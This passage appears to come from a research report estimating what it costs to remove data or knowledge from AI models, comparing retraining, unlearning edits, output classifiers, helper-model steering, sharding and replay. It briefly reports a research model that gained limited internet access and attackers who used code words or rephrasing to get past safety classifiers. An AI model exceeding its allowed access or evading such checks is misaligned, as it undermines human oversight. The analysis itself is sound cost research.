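Some figures are much higher. In August 2026 Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, put the cost of training one frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. Cisco sells networking equipment to data centres and benefits if people expect AI spending to be enormous. It is also unclear whether Patel meant only the final training run that produces the released model or included all the research that led up to it. The difference matters a great deal for removal,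 because a developer retraining a model already knows how to build it and would not have to repeat all that research.

Before a final training run, a company tries out ideas on small models, generates synthetic training text, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs account for 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai.

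MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In a year, MiniMax had spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai had spent $216 million. Denain and Wu matched each total to the models the company released over a year starting one quarter later, since companies pay for computing some months before a release. They estimated the FLOP used for each model and converted it into dollars with the formula above. To gauge the uncertainty, they repeated the conversion 50,000 times with different plausible utilisations and prices.

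Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024 depends on press reports. It includes $2 billion for research. Epoch got this number by assuming that the $1 billion in the reports was half of a cost spread over two years. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of the models, Epoch estimated the size of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, partly from satellite images, and assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days.

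The sample is only three companies, and each percentage has a wide margin of error. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. If the Hailuo models are left out of the final runs but their research stays in the total, the final runs' share of MiniMax's total spending falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosure mainly covers rented computing and leaves out the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu also note that they measured spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. The share of spending is still the right measure for what retraining costs.

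OpenAI's final training runs for about a year of releases made up 9.6% of its research and development bill, so using the whole bill as the price of retraining would overstate it about tenfold. The overstatement would be larger for a removal demand that concerned only one of those models. The same calculation puts the final runs for everything MiniMax released in 2025 at about $32 million in total.

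These percentages cover only computing. Cottier and colleagues studied four models in detail, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and found that staff made up 29–49% of development costs. Most of those people worked on problems that would not need solving again in a repeat run. A repeat run would still need engineers to monitor it for months, but it wouldn't need a research programme.

However, the developer may have to redo some of the earlier work. If it used an older model to write synthetic training text, and that model was trained on the material being removed, exact removal may require generating the text again. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as research, not as part of the final run. Regenerating it could be a large job for a model like K2-Horizon, given how much of its training text is machine-generated. A developer that filters out a whole subject may also have to test the new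 mix of data on smaller models first, but would not do so to remove 40 web pages.

### The bill after pretraining

The formula can also cover post-training, but post-training has to be calculated separately because it uses chips less efficiently. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts, the model first writes its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for this stage in their article and 1–10% in its appendix.

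For OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, Epoch guessed that post-training took between 1% and 30% as much computing as the base model. If the 5×10^26 FLOP in the worked example were all pretraining and post-training ran at 10% utilisation, post-training would add between $28 million and about $840 million. The upper figure is more than pretraining itself would cost. A developer that redoes pretraining has to pay for post-training again. It can reuse human-written demonstrations that contain none of the removed material, but the model has to generate new attempts.

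Retraining produces a new model with new faults. It may not refuse the same dangerous requests as its predecessor, so the old safety test results are weak evidence about it. The developer has to repeat the tests for biological and cyber risks, the attempts to get around the model's refusals, and any outside evaluation it has promised. Customers who have built products on the old model will want to check the new one too. Developers rarely publish what this testing costs. It needs far less computing than training, but it takes skilled people and adds weeks, and most of it can start only when training is nearly done.

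A popular base model also has other models built on it. Epoch presumes that OpenAI built the o-series on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and lists an image generator, a computer-using agent and a search product among the updates to GPT-4o. At the rates in the worked example, repeating GPT-4o's own training would cost only about $16 million to $80 million. But Epoch allows that the updates together may have taken as much computing as GPT-4o did, not counting the reasoning models. If the removal demand covers every model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, as the FTC's orders do, the developer has to rebuild all of these models and may have to contact every business that fine-tuned one of them.

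Retraining a model doesn't remove what distilled models have already learned from its outputs. A developer can retrain the distilled models it made itself, but it can't change those made by others. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If Anthropic retrained Claude without certain material, MiniMax's models would still keep whatever they had learned from the old version.

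### Months on the cluster

A developer with more chips can finish sooner for about the same money, since 400,000 chips for 42 days cost as much as 200,000 for 84. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Using all of that capacity at 35% utilisation, the run in the worked example would take 11 days. In practice, a cluster of that size loses more time to coordination, and its owner has other plans for it, including training bigger models. A run ten times as large, roughly what the trend since Grok 4 suggests, would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about 110 days.

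Developers have been training models for longer as well as buying more chips. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. In another analysis, which splits the growth in training compute into its causes, Epoch AI estimated that training time grew 1.53 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. Longer runs make retraining both slower and more expensive, while extra chips add to the expense but not the time.

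There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. Imagine a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A longer run does more computing, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and older methods. If progress makes computing e^g times as productive each year, a run of *L* years that ends on the chosen date achieves an amount of useful computing proportional to

*L* · e^(−*gL*)

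This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that chip performance at a given price grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. So *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's figure of 8.6 months. Epoch's confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. With the newer figure of 1.49 for chips, the best length falls to eight months. Epoch expected frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years.

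A developer who retrains a model to remove data only needs a clean model, not the best one possible. Still, by the time a long repeat of an old run has finished, the same chips could have produced a better model with newer methods, and that model would be just as clean if the developer left the material out. The longer the original run took, the less sense it makes to repeat it.

For a company that owns its chips, most of the cost of retraining is opportunity cost, the value of the other work the chips could have done. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chips would otherwise be idle, electricity is the main extra expense. The rest of the $490 million is opportunity cost, which a frontier developer would probably bear because its chips are unlikely to be idle.

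If the developer can rent 200,000 more chips at the market price, the opportunity cost is about what the formula gives. If it can't, its next model has to wait. At a growth rate of five times a year, the computing used for frontier models increases by about 45% in 84 days, so a developer that starts its next run 84 days late falls behind its competitors by about that much. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of that delay. It could be far more than $800 million for a company whose customers switch to whichever model is best, and close to nothing for one that had spare capacity.

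The $800 million cost of retraining is small relative to the largest developers' budgets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, as Epoch AI reports. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At those rates, either company spends $800 million in about a week. Those budgets also pay for research and for answering users, so a developer couldn't simply divert a week's spending to retraining. But OpenAI and Anthropic could very likely afford to retrain a model of this size at least once. The more serious objections are that retraining would occupy a big cluster for three months and that a second demand could arrive as soon as the run is over.

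OpenAI has recently paused training twice, though neither pause was to remove data or knowledge from a model. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. So a leading developer will delay its best models for about twelve days if it thinks the reason is good enough. The retraining run in the worked example would occupy its cluster for seven times as long.

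In June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites reports that this began when Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competing models could find them too. The government restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to remove any knowledge from them. Still, the episode gives some idea of what deleting a model would mean for a company with no replacement ready. The company would immediately be without its best product until it had trained and tested a new model.

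### Rebuilding an older model

Retraining a given model gets cheaper every year, even as the newest models get more expensive to train. How fast the cost falls depends on whether the developer repeats the original training process or only wants an equally good model.

If the developer reuses the old recipe, only cheaper chips lower the cost. At 1.49 times more performance per dollar each year, the $800 million run would cost about $540 million after one year and $360 million after two. If the developer also uses newer methods that cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, the cost would fall to about $180 million after one year and $40 million after two. Epoch's range for algorithmic progress is two to six times a year, so the cost after one year could be from $90 million to $270 million.

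Retraining with new methods, the cheaper option, is not strictly exact removal, because the original training procedure would not have produced the same model. In most cases this seems a technicality. Someone who wants an address removed doesn't care whether the developer kept its old training recipe, as long as the new model was not trained on the pages and the old one is gone. The change could matter to a business that relies on the old model's exact behaviour, but even a model retrained with the old recipe would behave somewhat differently.

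Studies of the cost of running a model find much faster declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score on difficult tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the decline at a factor of 13 a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on a test of doctoral-level science questions. In January 2025, achieving that score with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months the company had a far cheaper model that did equally well.

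These rates should not be applied to training. *The Price of Progress* attributes the decline partly to economic forces as well as to better chips and algorithms, and a developer that accepts a lower profit on each answer has not made its training cheaper. But the rates do show how quickly an old model loses its commercial value. After a year, rebuilding it might cost between a fifth and a quarter of the original price, while customers can buy the same performance elsewhere for perhaps a thirteenth of what they used to pay. A developer would therefore usually rather withdraw the model than retrain it, even once retraining has become cheap.

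## What patching a trained model costs

A developer can patch a trained model by editing its weights or by controlling what the system outputs. An edit that removes one person's details probably costs less than $1,000 in computing, even in a frontier model, and the developer pays for it once per model. Output controls add to the cost of every answer, so in a popular product they can eventually cost more than retraining.

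### How weight edits work

An edit uses the same procedure as training. The developer defines a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as intended, and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower it. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability the edited model assigns to a text *y*, and *P*₀(*y*) the probability the original model assigned to it.

Gradient ascent is the method that runs training in reverse. Over the forget set, it minimises the average of

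log *P*(*y*)

The logarithm of a probability has no lowest value, so this loss has no minimum at which the method would stop. The method keeps lowering the address's probability even after the address has become extremely unlikely, which soon damages the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and weakens the push as they become less likely. It minimises the average of

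−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(*P*(*y*)/*P*₀(*y*)))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the push fades. At the start NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β at 1, once the text has a hundredth of its original probability, the push is about a fiftieth as strong.

Representation methods work on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. The best known is RMU, which researchers introduced together with the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It minimises

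average over *F* of |*h*(*y*) − *c*·*u*|² + α · average over *R* of |*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)|²

Here *h* and *h*₀ are the activations of the edited and original models at one layer, *u* is a random direction, and *c* and α are constants. The first term scrambles how the model processes text in the forget set *F*, and the second preserves how it processes text in the retain set *R*. Developers usually add a similar retain term to gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text is called gradient difference.

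### Seconds on one chip

Most of these methods run for a fixed number of steps, after which the developer tests several saved versions and picks one. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) adds a stopping condition to the edit. At each position in a text to be forgotten, the method compares the score of the original next token with the combined score of the most likely alternatives. It lowers the original token's score only where that token is still too far ahead, and stops when few enough such tokens remain in a sample of 8 to 16 texts.

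The condition limits word-for-word copying. If the original token has a probability of at most one half at 45 of the 50 positions in a passage, the chance that the model reproduces the whole passage is at most one in 35 trillion. The limit doesn't apply to paraphrases, and the sample may miss a text that the model can still reproduce accurately.

Di Gennaro and colleagues timed their method against others on a model of 7 billion weights, using a single H100 chip. The model had to forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented people. In the table below, the forgetting score measures how much the wording of the model's answers differs from the answers it originally learned. The ability score measures performance on what it was supposed to keep.

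| Model or method | Time | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Forgetting | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Model retrained without the material | – | – | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Margin self-correction | 88 seconds | 5 cents | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 305 seconds | 17 cents | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 307 seconds | 17 cents | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 542 seconds | 30 cents | 0.35 | 0.60 |
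| NPO | 856 seconds | 48 cents | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gradient difference | 907 seconds | 50 cents | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| NPO with a retain term | 983 seconds | 55 cents | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The new method did less well on a collection of news articles. It finished in 139 seconds, but the model's score for the knowledge it should have kept fell from 55 to 23. NPO with a retain term left that score at 44 and took 68 minutes, which still cost only $2.26 in computing. Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO both reduced the score to zero.

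Larger jobs take hours. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to make coding models forget outdated functions, commands that software libraries have replaced with newer ones. The models had only 1.3 billion to 3 billion weights, but each had to forget between about 2,100 and 3,000 examples, and they ran on a slower chip. On average, gradient ascent took 4 hours, gradient difference took 8.3, and the slowest method, which also used examples of preferred answers, took 11.7.

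Nobody has published the cost of editing a frontier model, but the rule for training compute gives a rough estimate. The 40 web pages with someone's home address contain about 40,000 tokens. Ten passes over these pages and an equal amount of retained text would process 800,000 tokens. For a model with 2 trillion active weights, that takes about 10^19 FLOP, or $15 at the rates used for the $800 million retraining run. A model this large has to run across many chips, which would spend most of such a short job waiting for one another. Even at 1% utilisation, the edit would cost about $540.

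The edit is cheap because its cost depends on the size of the forget set, so its advantage over retraining shrinks when the target is a whole subject. If the subject makes up 8% of the training data, a single pass to reverse the training on all of that text would cost about $64 million, as much as the original training on it. Developers can instead edit with a small sample of the subject, but then they have to check that the model has also forgotten the rest.

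Theory offers less guidance on how much computing unlearning requires than it seemed to a year ago. A 2025 lower bound on the computing needed for approximate unlearning assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the argument for the bound no longer works. Approximate unlearning might still be hard in general, but showing this would require a different proof. The refutation doesn't reduce the computing that any existing method needs.

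### Filters and classifiers

The simplest output filter checks each answer against a list of forbidden strings, such as several spellings of an address. It needs almost no computation, but it misses anything that isn't on the list.

Some filters rewrite the answer instead of blocking it. Liu, He and colleagues describe a tool for outdated functions that cuts off the model's answer where the old function appears, inserts the new one and has the model continue from there. The extra computation depends on how often a filter has to rewrite an answer. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for a particular stranger's address, but a coding assistant may use an outdated function many times a day.

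A list of strings can't cover a subject such as chemical weapons, so developers use classifiers, which are models that detect whether a question or answer belongs to a forbidden category. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In another Anthropic experiment, filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raised them by about 25%.

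Anthropic then tried a classifier that examines the question and the answer together, because attackers had learned to disguise dangerous answers with code words that can be understood only from the question. It cut successful attacks by more than half but added 50% to the computing. The current system first runs a check that takes much less computing on every exchange, using activations that the model has already computed. It passes only suspicious exchanges to more powerful classifiers, and adds about 1% to the computing in total. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on this system, reports a 40-fold reduction from the earlier classifier's added computing, which is consistent with the 1% figure because a fortieth of 50% is 1.25%.

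The current system wrongly refuses about one harmless query in 2,000, far fewer than the first version did. At that rate, a service that handles a billion harmless queries would still refuse 500,000 of them.

OpenAI has used more computing in some cases. Small, fast classifiers pick out exchanges on topics such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then reviews them. This kind of safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing in some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Only part of that work resembles removal, because many of the exchanges don't involve knowledge that anyone wants taken out of the model.

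### Steering with small helper models

A classifier judges text that the model has already produced or is about to send. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, intervene earlier, when the model chooses each token. They train two small helper models, one with the unwanted material and one without it. For every possible next token, the system then calculates

adjusted score = large model's score + α · (score from the helper without the material − score from the helper with it)

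Suppose the text so far is "She lives at". The helper trained on the 40 pages gives the correct house number a high score and the other helper doesn't, so the difference lowers the large model's score for that number. On most other text the two helpers give similar scores, so the large model's choice hardly changes.

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If the large model has *N* weights and each of its two helpers has *n*, the operations per token rise from about 2*N* to 2(*N* + 2*n*), an increase of 2*n*/*N*. Two helpers with 1 billion weights each add 20% to the computation for a model with 10 billion. Merchant and Levy measured more than 1,200 combinations of models, and the results were close to this formula. The helpers run on other chips at the same time, so answers usually took less than 0.1% longer.

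With the same helpers, the increase for a model with 2 trillion active weights would be only 0.1%, but it isn't known whether such small helpers could steer such a large model. In the TOFU tests, the large model had 8 billion weights, only about eight times as many as each helper. When the helpers came from a different model family than the large model, the best overall score fell from 0.85 to 0.59.

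Training the helpers could be the bigger expense. Merchant and Levy fine-tuned existing small models, which is enough when the people to be forgotten are invented. But an existing small model's training data may already include a real person's address, so the developer might have to train a clean helper from scratch. That would cost about $400,000 for a model with 1 billion weights trained on 42 trillion tokens.

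For text that a model repeats word for word, the developer may not need helper models. Merchant and Levy replaced them with simple statistics on which word tends to follow the previous two, which added almost no computation per answer. This did surprisingly well on some of the news tests but failed almost entirely on the TOFU questions, which ask for the same facts in less predictable ways.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

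Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing to answer its users. That is plausible for a leading developer, since OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026. Small percentages then become large sums:

| Output control | Added computing | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two helpers of 1 billion weights on a model with 2 trillion (untested) | 0.1% | $20 million |
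| Anthropic's current classifiers | about 1% | $200 million |
| The same two helpers on a model with 10 billion weights | 20% | $4 billion |
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% | $4.7 billion |
| Anthropic's classifier that reads both sides of every exchange | 50% | $10 billion |

If the control adds 1% to the cost of answering users, the company would need four years to spend as much as the $800 million retraining run, and it would probably have replaced the model by then. At 4%, the control would cost the same as retraining over one year. At 20%, it would pass $800 million in about ten weeks. For a smaller company that spends $100 million a year on answering users, a 20% overhead is only $20 million a year, so retraining a frontier model makes no financial sense.

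The comparison assumes that the company could switch the control off after retraining, which is probably true when the demand is to remove one person's address. But a company that retrained its model without texts on biological weapons would very likely keep its classifiers, because the new model could still work with dangerous material that a user supplies. One classifier also covers many subjects, so it would be unfair to attribute its whole cost to a single removal demand.

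A weight edit costs the same whether the model later writes a thousand answers or a trillion. Merchant and Levy show how to turn steering into such an edit. They trained the large model to imitate its own steered output on the forget set, after which it no longer needed the helpers. If the forget set has *d* tokens and this training makes *e* passes over it, the edit becomes cheaper than steering once the model has processed more than

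*e* · *d* · (1 + 3*N*/2*n*)

tokens. For the 40 pages, ten passes, and helpers a tenth the size of the model, that is 6.4 million tokens, or 12,800 answers of 500 tokens each. A popular chatbot would get through that very quickly, while a bank testing an investment strategy on a private copy might never reach it.

Based on computing alone, a developer with many users should nearly always choose an edit over a filter. But a filter is faster to add, and the developer can switch it off if it blocks the wrong things. An edit changes the model for everyone, and its worst effects may appear in answers unrelated to the removal demand.

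### What the benchmarks leave out

The timings above don't include finding the forget set, which a developer has to do first. To find every page about one person, including those that misspell the address, the developer might run a small language model over all the training text. For a model with 1 billion weights and a text of 42 trillion tokens, this would cost about $135,000, thousands of times as much as the $15 edit. One pass could search for many people at once, but someone would still have to read the doubtful cases.

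The developer may also have to build a separate forget set for each model. Liu, He and colleagues started from 145 outdated functions and collected real code where each might appear. They had every model complete each piece of code five times, and kept an example for a model only if its completions included the old function at least once. The three models had different forget sets because they had learned to complete code differently.

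Lost ability may be the most serious drawback of patching. Merchant and Levy measured general ability on TOFU relative to a score of 1.00 for the original model. Gradient ascent lowered it to 0.87, NPO to 0.82 and RMU to 0.69, while steering left it at 0.95 to 1.00. RMU made the model forget a good deal in these tests but almost nothing in those of Di Gennaro and colleagues, so the result depends on how carefully someone tunes the method.

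An edit that uses a few dollars of computing can ruin a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. In the coding models, removing outdated functions could also damage general programming ability. Qwen2.5-Coder originally solved 52% of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt. It solved 43% after gradient ascent and 51% after gradient difference. Training it on random answers in place of the outdated functions removed them very thoroughly, but the model then solved only 0.6% of the problems.

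The damage is hard to avoid because unwanted knowledge is seldom stored in weights that nothing else uses. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) tried to find such weights in small image classifiers. They scored how much each weight mattered for the images they wanted to keep and, separately, for the images they wanted to delete. They froze weights that mattered only for the kept images and reset those that mattered only for the deleted ones. They moved weights that mattered for both in a direction chosen to leave performance on the kept images unchanged, at least for small steps.

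Only 0.06% of the weights were used solely for the deleted images, while most of the weights in active use were used for both the deleted and the retained images. The method worked well for deleting a whole category of images, but less well when the target closely resembled something the model had to keep. In one test with a subcategory, the edited classifier still recognised 50% of the deleted images, compared with 23% for a retrained one.

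Patching may do less damage to larger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues repeated their edits on a family of language models of different sizes. The larger models kept more of their general ability, and the edits removed about as much of the targeted material as they did in the small ones. However, the largest model had only around 7 billion weights, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

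The developer also has to test each version before releasing it. Merchant and Levy tried eight learning rates and up to ten passes for the fine-tuning methods, giving up to 80 candidates per method. Suppose a developer does the same with a model of 2 trillion active weights, and each candidate answers 10,000 test questions at 1,000 tokens per answer. At 10% utilisation, the tests would cost about $225 per candidate and $18,000 for all 80. Margin self-correction avoids much of this testing because its stopping point is set automatically, but the developer would still have to check the final version.

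These checks have to cover much more than the removed material. After gradient ascent, Qwen2.5-Coder gave its original answer to only 53% of unrelated coding prompts, compared with 95% after gradient difference. A developer who saw such changes in a commercial model would also want to repeat at least some of the safety tests, including those that need outside experts. The edit itself fits easily within the month the GDPR allows for a first reply, but finding the pages and testing the result could take most of that time.

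A stricter test is whether an attacker could tell the edited model from one that never saw the material. To run it, Vahedifar and colleagues trained 16 extra models, each on a different selection of the data, and applied the same edit to all of them. Retraining one of their classifiers takes about 11 minutes, so the extra models added roughly three hours. For a frontier model, the same test would cost about 16 times as much as the retraining run the edit was meant to avoid.

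## Ways of training that make later removal cheaper

A developer that expects removal demands can plan before training to divide the data among several models, log the training run so that it can repeat only part of it, or keep risky data in parts of the model that are easy to delete. Each method adds expense up front and requires the developer to guess what people will later want removed. Hazardous knowledge is the easiest to predict, and filtering it out before pretraining would cost less than 0.1% of a frontier training run. For personal data scattered across the web, most of the savings disappear after a few dozen deletions.

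### Training on shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed the best-known method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the data at random into *S* equal shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training, so a document affects only the model whose shard contains it. To answer a question, the system takes a vote among all the models or averages their predictions. To delete a document, the developer retrains one model on its shard without that document, which takes about 1/*S* of the computing used for the original training. This counts as exact removal because none of the resulting models has trained on the document.

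Within a shard, the developer can add the data in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice. Retraining then starts from the last checkpoint saved before the deleted document was added. Each stage trains on all the slices so far, so the later stages take longer. Even with many slices, the developer has to repeat about two-thirds of the shard's training on average.

The savings shrink as deletions accumulate. Suppose *K* deletions arrive together and each falls in a random shard. One deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

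*S* · (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*)

The table applies this to the $800 million training run, split into 20 shards that cost $40 million each.

| Deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $40 million |
| 10 | 8.0 | $321 million |
| 20 | 12.8 | $513 million |
| 40 | 17.4 | $697 million |
| 60 | 19.1 | $763 million |
| 100 | 19.9 | $795 million |

Bourtoule and colleagues found in their experiments that sharding stopped saving time at around three deletions per shard, which would be about 60 deletions across the 20 shards here. Removing one person's home address means deleting the 40 web pages that contain it. If those pages are scattered at random among the shards, about 17 of the 20 models would need retraining.

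More shards would help, up to a point. If a developer received 530 removal items a month, a hundredth of Google's volume, it would need about 765 shards to keep each month's retraining to half a full run. Each shard would have 55 billion tokens, about half of what Wei and colleagues used to train a model with only 8 billion weights.

A developer that can predict which data people will want removed should group it in a few shards. For example, people-search pages and forum posts could go in two or three shards, and public-domain books in the others. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest this kind of grouping but warn that it could be unfair. People whom a biased model serves badly may be more likely to withdraw their data, and isolating that data could make the model even worse for them.

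Sharding also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. On two simple tasks, one of which was reading house numbers from photographs, using 20 shards of 50 slices each made removal 2.5 to 4.6 times as fast, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, removal was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct category was among the system's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points, from about 93%.

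A language model trained on separate shards would probably lose many rare facts. With 20 shards, a fact found in 16 documents appears less than once per shard on average, so hardly any of the 20 models would learn it and a vote among them couldn't recover it.

Answering questions would also cost more, because every model in the collection has to process every question, as Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*. With 20 full-size models, a company that now spends $20 billion a year on answering users would spend $400 billion. It could make each model a twentieth of the size, but then it would be offering a group of small models instead of a frontier model. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, consider SISA impractical for language models because of the cost of storing, retraining and running all these models.

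Sharding reduces accuracy much less when it applies only to fine-tuning. Bourtoule and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, using a smaller set of pictures split into 10 shards. Its five-guess accuracy fell by less than one point. But this method reduces the retraining needed only when the data to be removed was used for fine-tuning. For a language model, the 40 web pages are in the data used to train the shared starting model.

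### Replaying part of a training run

A developer that trains a single model can still avoid repeating the whole run if it has saved checkpoints and a precise record of the training that followed. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that does this and tested it on models of up to 2.8 billion weights. For each small batch of text, the training program writes a 32-byte record containing the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and some checks against corruption. A separate list gives the documents in each batch, in order.

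When a removal demand arrives, the developer finds the first batch that contains anything from the forget set, loads the last checkpoint from before that batch, and reruns training from there. The program replaces each forgotten document with dummy text that has no effect on the weights. The replay doesn't need the forgotten documents, so the developer can delete them before it starts.

The dummies keep all the other documents in their original places. If the developer removed the forget set without adding dummies, later batches would combine different documents and the weights would come out slightly different, as they did each time Abdullah X tried it. Both methods count as retraining without the forget set. The advantage of dummies is that an auditor with the same log, data and equipment should get exactly the same weights and can compare them number by number.

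Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the training examples for the largest model, Pythia 2.8B, and compared the replayed model with a separate run without those examples. All 2,775,208,960 weights matched. Replay was also exact for two smaller models. However, the separate run used much of the same code as the replay, so a mistake in that code could have affected both and gone unnoticed.

Replay took 3,136 seconds, and the original training had taken 3,183, so it saved almost nothing. With *m* documents scattered at random through a run, the developer has to replay everything after the first of them, which is on average a fraction

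*m*/(*m* + 1)

of the run. That is half for one document, 95% for 20 and almost 98% for 40. On the $800 million run, removing the address would cost about $780 million.

Documents used late in the training run are much cheaper to remove. When the forget set came only from the later part of training, Abdullah X had to replay 41% of the steps, and more frequent checkpoints would have reduced that. A developer could therefore train last on the text most likely to attract removal demands. If every page about a private individual came in the last tenth of the run, removing any of them would cost at most $80 million. But developers usually want their best text at the end, as the K2 Team did with K2-Horizon, and people-search pages are far from the best text.

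Storage is a small problem by comparison. For Pythia 2.8B, the log and the document list took up 0.037% as much space as one checkpoint. A hundred checkpoints of a model the size of K2-Horizon would need at least 76 terabytes, which is cheap next to the training run. The developer would have to discard every checkpoint made after the model first trained on a forgotten document, since that document has influenced all of them. The document list can also compromise privacy if it identifies documents by details such as a web address containing a person's name.

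Scale may be the hardest problem. All of these tests ran on a single chip and covered fine-tuning or continued training of existing models. A frontier run adds up results from many thousands of chips. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and later training steps magnify the difference. Nobody has shown exact replay under those conditions. The method also cannot help with models that developers have already trained without a log.

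### Keeping data in separable parts

Data is easiest to remove if it never reached the main weights. A developer can freeze a base model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the new data. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a large table of weights *W* with

*W* + *B* · *A*

where *B* and *A* are much thinner tables. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, *B* might have only 16 columns and *A* only 16 rows, which makes the adapter 0.4% of the size of *W*. Deleting *B* and *A* gives back the base model exactly.

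A company that trains one adapter per customer can remove what it learned from a departing customer's data by deleting one file. If many people's data went into the same adapter, the company has to retrain that adapter to remove one person's data, and the same calculations as for shards apply on a smaller scale. Al Mahmud and colleagues describe a system of this kind for product recommendations. It answers as fast as an ordinary model, but it uses a lot of memory and doesn't scale well to large datasets.

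A developer can also leave the weights alone and put a few worked examples in the prompt. Removing an example then means taking it out of the prompt. However, if the developer chose the examples by comparing the whole dataset, exact removal requires choosing again without the deleted example. Muresanu and colleagues designed a selection method called ERASE that does this with little computation. It sorts similar examples into clusters and uses the one nearest the centre of each. Because it rounds the centres to a coarse grid, deleting one example rarely moves them. The average amount of computation per deletion doesn't depend on the size of the model or the dataset.

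The longer prompt makes every question more expensive to answer, so Muresanu and colleagues calculate a break-even point:

questions per removal demand = (cost of retraining − cost of choosing again) ÷ extra cost per question

On a set of sports questions, ERASE with two examples in the prompt used less computation than fine-tuning as long as there were fewer than about 5,200 questions per removal demand. An office tool that answers 1,000 questions a day would have to receive a demand at least every five days for ERASE to use less computation. Adding examples makes the answers more accurate but increases the computation needed for each one.

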